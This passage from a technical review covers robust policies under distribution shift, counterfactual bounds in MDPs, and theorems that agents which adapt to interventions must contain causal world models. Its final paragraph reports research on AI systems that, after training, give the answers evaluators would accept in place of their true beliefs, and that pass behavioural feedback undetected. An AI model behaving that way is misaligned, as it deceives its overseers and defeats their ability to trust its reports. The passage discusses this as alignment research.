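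Their simplest case is a one-step decision with an extra variable W that the action does not affect. Suppose that in the first dataset, action 1 has an average reward of 0.9 when W = 0 and 0.2 when W = 1, while action 0 always has a reward of 0.5. W equals 1 in 20% of cases, so action 1 averages 0.76 and looks better. If the second dataset shows that W equals 1 in 70% of cases in the target region, action 1 will average 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41 there, and action 0 is better. This calculation takes the reward mechanism from the first dataset and the distribution of W from the second.

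Hidden confounders complicate the calculation, because the transition frequencies in the log then do not show what an action would do. For MDPs, Liao and colleagues make three main assumptions:

- The next observed and hidden states depend on the past only through the current observed and hidden states, the action and W.
- Given the observed state, W is independent of the action and the hidden state.
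- The next observed state and the reward are each a function of the observed state, the action and W, plus noise. The noise may depend on the hidden state but, given the observed and hidden states, is independent of the action and W.

The third assumption makes the confounding additive, so hidden variables can raise or lower an outcome but cannot change how it responds to an action. Instrumental variables can then help recover the reward and transition functions if the data vary enough.

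To allow for estimation error, Liao and colleagues choose the policy with the best worst case over all models that remain plausible given the logged data. This worst case covers sampling error in the model of one specified target, not a range of possible targets. They prove bounds on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, assuming normal noise and linear function approximation for MDPs. For one-step decisions with linear models, the bound is proportional to 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. Their numerical experiments support the method. But the user has to state which mechanisms each source shares with the target, and more data from the same sources will not correct a mistake in those assumptions.

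### Worst cases over compatible causal models

Even exact transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened in a particular past episode under different actions. Similarly, the recovery rates in the earlier drug trial did not determine what would have happened to a particular patient. Buesing and colleagues use a single SCM to answer such questions, but other SCMs with the same transition probabilities can imply different answers.

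Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers over all compatible SCMs. Suppose the observed transition had probability p, and another state and action would lead to some next state with probability q. Each transition happens for a certain share of the noise values. The two shares overlap by at least p + q − 1, if that is positive, and by at most the smaller of p and q. Dividing by p gives bounds on the counterfactual probability:

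max(0, (p + q − 1)/p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q/p).

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the counterfactual probability is between 0.44 and 0.56. If p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, it can be anything from 0 to 1.

Lally and colleagues add two assumptions to narrow such ranges. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the outcome that occurred cannot become less likely in the counterfactual case, and the other possible outcomes cannot become more likely. Under counterfactual stability, the outcome can change to another only if the new state and action increase the other outcome's relative likelihood.

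In their example, state 0 can lead to states 0, 1 and 2, and the observed move was to state 1. From state 1, the process would move to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. Both outcomes were possible in the observed case but did not occur, so monotonicity prevents either probability from rising. Because they must add up to 1, they stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max model, an SCM that researchers often use for these questions, gives 0.35 and 0.65.

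The bounds define an interval MDP, in which an opponent chooses each counterfactual probability from its range, and a robust Bellman equation gives the policy with the best worst case. The opponent can choose separately for each state and action, a property called rectangularity. Lally and colleagues prove this property instead of assuming it, by showing that every combination the opponent can choose corresponds to some compatible causal model. Rectangularity therefore doesn't make the answer too pessimistic here, although it did for friction.

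They compared their policies with Gumbel-max policies on 100 randomly sampled episodes from each of five test problems. The table gives the average worst-case value over the compatible models.

| Test problem | Robust policy | Gumbel-max policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation, more predictable | 346 | 304 |
| Grid navigation, less predictable | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis treatment | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 37 | 3 |
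| Aircraft control | −99 | −221 |

The robust policies were designed to maximise this measure, so their lead is unsurprising, but its size shows how much the choice of SCM can matter. Results for average reward were mixed. For a sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average, although neither policy reliably improved on what had happened. The closed-form bounds also made the counterfactual model 4 to 251 times faster to build.

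Lally and colleagues assume known transition probabilities and no hidden confounders. Their worst case is taken over different explanations of one past episode in an unchanged environment. The choice among compatible SCMs does not affect a policy's expected reward in future episodes.

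## Whether an agent that adapts to interventions must have a causal model

The methods in the earlier sections start from a modeller's assumptions about mechanisms. Yet people and some machines adapt well to new circumstances without being given a causal model. Richens and Everitt prove that, under strict conditions, an agent that adapts well enough must have learned one.

Earlier results do not settle the question. Richens and Everitt point out that the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function may be trivial. Many readers wrongly take the theorem to show that anyone who controls a system well must have a model of it. The theory of transportability determines what causal knowledge a learner needs if all its assumptions take the form of a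 graph, but a learner might succeed by using other kinds of regularities.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

In the theorem, an agent is a function that takes a description of an intervention σ and returns a policy π_σ for the altered environment. The definition does not specify how the agent arrives at its policies. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and has to adjust without first trying out decisions on the new patients. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition. Its example is an AI system that reports the weather and learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows "no wind". A capable system then ignores the gauge and estimates the wind from its other measurements.

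The agent's regret must be at most δ under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables. These interventions may change several variables at once, including ones the agent never observes, and may hide some of the agent's observations. The list of variables must include every common cause of variables on the list.

The agent's decision must not affect any environmental variable that influences the reward. The dosing example meets this condition because the dose changes neither the variant nor the marker. The warehouse robot example does not, because the robot's push changes the crate's position, which determines the reward.

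The best policy must also depend on the distribution of the environment's variables. If the high dose were right for every patient, an agent could always give it and adapt perfectly while knowing nothing about the variant or the marker.

The theorem also assumes that every variable has finitely many values and that whoever reconstructs the model knows the reward function and the list of variables. It holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that the exceptions require exact coincidences among the parameters. One kind of exception is an environment where a variable changes the spread of the reward but not its average. Such a variable never alters the best decision, so decisions contain no information about it.

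If δ = 0, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and all the conditional distributions for the variables that directly or indirectly affect the reward. These variables include those that affect it only through the decision, as the marker does. If δ is small but positive, the policies determine an approximate model, and the errors in its probabilities grow linearly with δ. The approximate graph contains no false arrows but may lack some weak ones.

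The reconstructed model is a causal Bayesian network, so it doesn't cover what would have happened to a particular patient.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. Someone who knows the network can find the best policy under any soft intervention and for any reward that depends on the network's variables. If each probability in the network is wrong by at most a small ε, the regret grows linearly with ε. So for decisions that do not affect the environment, an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret under all these interventions.

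### Reading a probability from a decision

The core of the proof is a way to measure a probability by watching when an agent changes its mind. Suppose an agent guesses the value of a variable X, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Someone now announces that, with probability q, X will be set to 0 regardless of its original value. The probability that X = 1 falls to (1 − q)p, so 1 remains the better guess as long as (1 − q)p is above one half. The best guess therefore switches from 1 to 0 at

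q = 1 − 1/(2p).

An observer who doesn't know p can infer it by announcing different values of q and recording the agent's guesses. If the agent switches its guess at q = 0.375, then p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8. If the agent guesses 0 from the start, p is below one half, and the observer can find p by announcing instead that X will sometimes be set to 1.

An agent with regret of at most δ may switch a little too early or too late. The average loss from a wrong guess is |2(1 − q)p − 1|, so the agent can switch wherever this loss is at most δ. The observer's estimate of p then lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ).

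| Regret bound | Possible switching points | Estimates of p when p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.363 to 0.388 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 0.344 to 0.406 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.313 to 0.438 | 0.73 to 0.89 |

For small δ, the error is about pδ, so it grows linearly, as in the theorem. With a bound of 0.6 or more, the agent could guess 0 for every q, and the observer would learn very little.

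The same method works for any reward function. Let A be the unknown advantage of the agent's preferred action over another action. The observer mixes in, with probability q, an intervention that fixes every variable at values for which the other action is better by a known amount B. The two actions are equally good when (1 − q)A = qB, so the value of q at which the agent switches actions gives A = Bq/(1 − q). In the guessing example, B = 1 and q = 0.375, so A = 0.6, which is the difference between 0.8 and 0.2.

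### From probabilities to arrows

Switching points also show which variables affect which. The table considers a doctor in the dosing story who adapts perfectly to every announced change but can never observe the variant. In each row, an announced intervention applies to a fraction q of the patients.

| Patients outside the fraction q | Patients in the fraction q | What the doctor sees | Dose switches at | Conclusion |
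|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Made non-carriers | Nothing | 0.167 | 60% are carriers |
| Marker set to positive | Also made non-carriers | Nothing | 0.167 | 60% are still carriers |
| All made carriers | Made non-carriers with a positive marker | A positive marker | 0.474 | 90% of carriers test positive |
| All made non-carriers | Made carriers with a positive marker | A positive marker | 0.091 | 10% of non-carriers test positive |

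The first two rows have the same switching point, and setting the marker to negative would not change it, so the marker does not affect the variant. The last two rows have different switching points, so the variant affects the marker. The observer has recovered the arrow and its probabilities from the doctor's choice of dose alone.

Finding the distribution of a more distant cause takes one more step. Suppose ancestry affects the variant, and 80% of people in one group and 40% in another are carriers. We can find these two figures by announcing that all patients come from one group, and then from the other. When ancestry is left alone, the switching point gives an overall carrier rate of 60%. If r is the share of the first group, then 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.6, so r = 0.5.

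The general proof works backwards from the reward in this way, using the mechanisms already recovered to solve for the next one. To check whether one variable directly causes another, the observer changes the first while holding all variables other than these two fixed. If the second variable's distribution changes, there is an arrow from the first to the second. Working backwards matches the intuition in the online explanation *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* that an agent can control the reward despite disturbances only if it accounts for the reward's causes, then their causes, and so on.

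Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 environments with random probabilities and rewards. Each had one decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, X and Y, with an arrow either from X to Y or from Y to X. The simulated agent chose at random between the two options whenever the worse one stayed within the regret bound. With a bound equal to 30% of the original difference in expected reward between the options, the reconstruction still found the correct arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with the bound.

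The agents in this simulation were calculated from the true model, with mistakes added. The test therefore shows that the reconstruction tolerates mistakes in a very small problem, but not that trained agents adapt well enough for the theorem to apply.

### One fixed policy or a policy for each change

"Robust" has two meanings here. In most of the earlier sections, a robust policy was a single rule with a good worst-case reward. The theorem concerns an agent that is told of each change and returns a different policy for it. In the dosing example, these two kinds of robustness require different knowledge.

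| Announced state of the marker | High dose for everyone | Best policy for that state |
|---|---|---|
| As in the training hospitals | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated to the variant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reversed | 0.6 | 0.9 |

To choose the fixed policy, a hospital needs to know that most patients are carriers and that the marker may change in any of these ways, but it doesn't need to estimate how the variant affects the marker. The adaptive policy does better in two of the three rows, where the fixed policy has a regret of 0.3, but it depends on knowing how the variant affects the marker and how the announced change alters that relation.

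No fixed policy for this problem can have a low regret bound under the theorem's full set of interventions. These interventions can give every patient the same marker reading and make either dose the right one. A fixed policy can then guarantee at most 0.5, by the argument in the first section, while the best policy earns 1. The theorem therefore does not imply that the invariant policies of the earlier sections contain a causal model. These policies can ignore most of the system, although choosing one still requires some knowledge of which relations are stable.

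The right way to adapt can depend on causal direction even with two variables. The two linear models in the second section have the same data distribution, and in both the best prediction of Y from X is 0.6x. Suppose someone announces that Y has risen by 1 for everyone. If X causes Y, the best prediction becomes 0.6x + 1. If Y causes X, X has already risen in response, and the best prediction becomes 0.6x + 0.64. An agent that has seen only the original data can't tell which correction to make.

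Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting a predictor sometimes implicitly requires causal discovery. If an algorithm produces low-regret predictors for all the relevant shifts, its training data and built-in assumptions must be enough to determine the causal relations. Data on X alone from the new environment could help in this example, because a change in Y alters the distribution of X only if Y causes X.

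### When decisions affect the environment

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, which excludes most control problems. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents that adapt to shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. Their workshop paper *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) gives an algorithm for reconstructing the model from an agent that adapts optimally.

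In its worked example, an agent chooses D, which affects B, and B may affect A. The reward is 1 if D equals A. The observer first fixes B at 0, and the agent chooses 0. Next, the observer announces that A will be set to 1 with some probability, and the agent switches to 1 when this probability reaches 2/7. By the earlier formula, A was 0 with probability 1/(2 × 5/7) = 0.7. Repeating the procedure with B fixed at 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0, so there is an arrow from B to A.

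Fixing B stops the decision from affecting it, and the rest of the calculation is then the same as before. But the procedure can't recover how the decision affects B. The algorithm takes as given the decision's direct effects, the other causes of the variables the decision affects, and the arrows among these variables.

How much the algorithm has left to discover under these assumptions depends on the problem. In another of the paper's examples, an agent controls a sprinkler and earns a reward for keeping the grass wet without wasting water. The month affects the chance of rain, and the rain and the sprinkler affect the grass. The assumptions supply the whole graph and the mechanism for wet grass, so only the probabilities of the months, and of rain in each month, are unknown. The algorithm would have more to recover in a system with many variables that the agent doesn't directly affect.

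The extension also covers several agents in one environment. Under the paper's conditions, an observer can reconstruct the model from one agent that adapts optimally and use it to calculate good policies for the others. For decisions in sequence, the algorithm treats the previous action as an ordinary random variable and recovers the arrows within and between two consecutive time steps. If the mechanisms stay the same over time, these arrows describe the whole process. If the mechanisms vary, the two steps may not represent the rest of the process. For example, irrigation has almost no effect on a farm's soil moisture in the rainy season, so an observer who studied only rainy days would conclude that there was no arrow from irrigation to soil moisture.

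### Many goals in a single environment

An agent can also show its competence by pursuing many goals in one unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with finitely many states. The agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

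The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5, a depth of 201 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.053. If the failure rate is 0.5, the bound rises only to 0.071. An agent that can pursue sufficiently long goals must therefore have information about the transitions, even if it often fails. However, the error may be large relative to the probability of a rare transition.

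The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. For example, the warehouse robot could choose between a goal that requires at most k of its next 200 pushes to succeed and one that requires more than k. If its first action shows which goal it has chosen, an observer can vary k to find where the choice changes. That point is close to the median number of successes, and dividing it by 200 estimates the probability that one push succeeds.

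Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. To move the crate in one step, the robot needs to know only which action is more likely to work. Single decisions were enough in the theorem of Richens and Everitt because the observer could adjust an announced probability until two actions were equally good. Here, longer goals allow a similarly fine comparison.

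This world model describes what the agent's own actions do in one environment. It need not separate the state into mechanisms or predict what would happen if one of them changed. A robot could know exactly how often its pushes succeed on the current floor without knowing that friction affects them. To adapt when told about a change in friction, the robot would also need the kind of knowledge covered by the first theorem.

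### Agents that are not told what changed

Many agents are not told what has changed in their environment and have to work it out from experience. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study what such an agent's memory must contain in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* They consider two versions of an environment, or domains, that require different actions in the same state. An agent that performs nearly as well as possible in both must usually reach that state with a different memory in each domain. Otherwise it would choose its action in the same way in both, and would often be wrong in at least one.

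They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distance between the two distributions of memories is at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, with one term for each domain:

η = ε/(ρλᵗΔ).

ε is the agent's shortfall from the best possible value in that domain, ρ is the minimum probability of reaching the state at time t, λ is the discount factor, and Δ is the loss in value from a wrong action in that state. If ρ = 1, λᵗ = 0.9, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.09, each η is 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8.

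Memories that differ between domains need not contain a model, since a single bit could record which domain the agent is in. A second theorem adds the stronger condition that the memory contains enough information to estimate the value of every action for a family of test goals, which depend on what happens in the next step. An observer can then decode approximate transition probabilities from the memory, with an error of at most twice the sum of the error in the estimated values and the error from using a limited set of test goals.

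The experiments used a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent must reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in half the cases the controls for up and down are swapped. The table gives average success rates over eight training runs.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Short window of recent steps and actions | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network that sees states | 0.75 |
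| Recurrent network that sees states and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but told whether the controls are swapped | 1.00 |

The result for the agent without memory overstates how much the lack of memory hurts. Committing to one direction at the fork would succeed half the time, but training did not find that policy. A recurrent network given information about the controls also reached only 0.78, so the other recurrent networks may have failed partly because they were hard to train, not just because they lacked information.

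Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. At the first visit to the fork, accuracy was at chance for all the agents that had not been told about the swap, because the corridor gives no clue. On later visits, after an agent had tried an arm and returned, accuracy was 97% to 100% for the agents with memory and 50% for the agent without. The theorem's guarantee can't apply to the first visit, since an agent with no information about the swap can't choose well enough there in both domains.

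Decoding the transitions was harder. For the recurrent network that saw only states, the decoder mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, while always predicting the most frequent position was wrong 46% of the time. For the network that also saw actions, the error rates were 28% and 48%.

### How demanding the premises are

One objection to the original theorem is that telling the agent which intervention has occurred already gives it a lot of information. The agent must also understand a message such as "the marker is now reversed", which most trained policies cannot receive. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, because an agent that succeeds without the announcement would also succeed if it received the announcement and ignored it. Any knowledge the agent needs to adapt to announced changes is therefore also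 necessary when changes are unannounced.

The reply is logically sound, but it applies only to agents that succeed without being told about the intervention, and in some problems no agent can. In the running example, a policy that receives neither an announcement nor any feedback can't distinguish γ = 1 from γ = −1, so its maximum regret is at least 0.179. With regret that high, the theorem can show at most that the agent has a rough causal model. An agent that can observe rewards might learn the sign of γ, but it would make mistakes while learning.

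Another difficulty is the number of interventions the theorem covers. Twenty binary variables can all be fixed at once in more than a million ways, and the theorem also covers every mixture of these. No real doctor has shown low regret under all of them. The worst-case computing time of Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Richens and Everitt acknowledge this limitation. They expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have a less complete causal model, but they do not prove how much the model must contain. In the dosing story, a doctor who adapts only to changes in the marker must know something about the share of carriers and the marker's accuracy. But we could not tell from the doctor's choices whether ancestry affects the variant, so the doctor's model may lack that information.

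The proof shows that the agent's decisions are enough to determine the relations among hidden variables far upstream. The premise is strong, since an agent that responds correctly to every intervention evidently knows a lot about interventions. But Richens and Everitt point out that the observer sees only one variable respond, the agent's decision. The decisions might have depended on only a few summary facts about the reward, so the result is less obvious than the premise may make it seem.

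### Recoverable from behaviour or represented inside

Even an agent that meets every premise might not contain anything that resembles a causal model. The agent in the guessing example could store the single instruction "switch at 0.375". An observer who knows the reward function can calculate from this that p = 0.8, but the agent need not represent 0.8 or calculate it. In principle, an agent could store a table with a policy for every intervention. The theorem doesn't rule out such a table, but its enormous size is a reason to expect a more compact representation in practice.

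Richens and Everitt call the agent's set of policies "informationally equivalent" to a causal model because both determine the same answers to questions about the environment. Richens and colleagues similarly write that the policy encodes the world model, on the grounds that an algorithm can extract it. They note that researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks also treat the existence of such a method as evidence that a network has learned a model. These replies establish that the information is present, but showing that the agent uses it in the form of a model requires evidence about its internal workings.

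Richens and Everitt cite some of that evidence, from experiments on a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered it, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could not occur in the training data. This shows that the network used the representation, which decoding alone would not establish. But the experiments tested for a representation of the state of a simple game with fixed rules, not for a causal model that can accommodate changes to the rules.

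An agent may also have the information without reporting it. Friedl and colleagues study the training of AI systems to answer questions about things their developers cannot observe. Such training could produce a system that reports its own beliefs, or one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge correct. The two systems behave identically during training if the evaluators make no mistakes there, but they may differ later in cases that the evaluators misjudge. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. An observer might therefore reconstruct an accurate causal model from a system's decisions under many interventions and still receive false answers when asking the system about the same variables.
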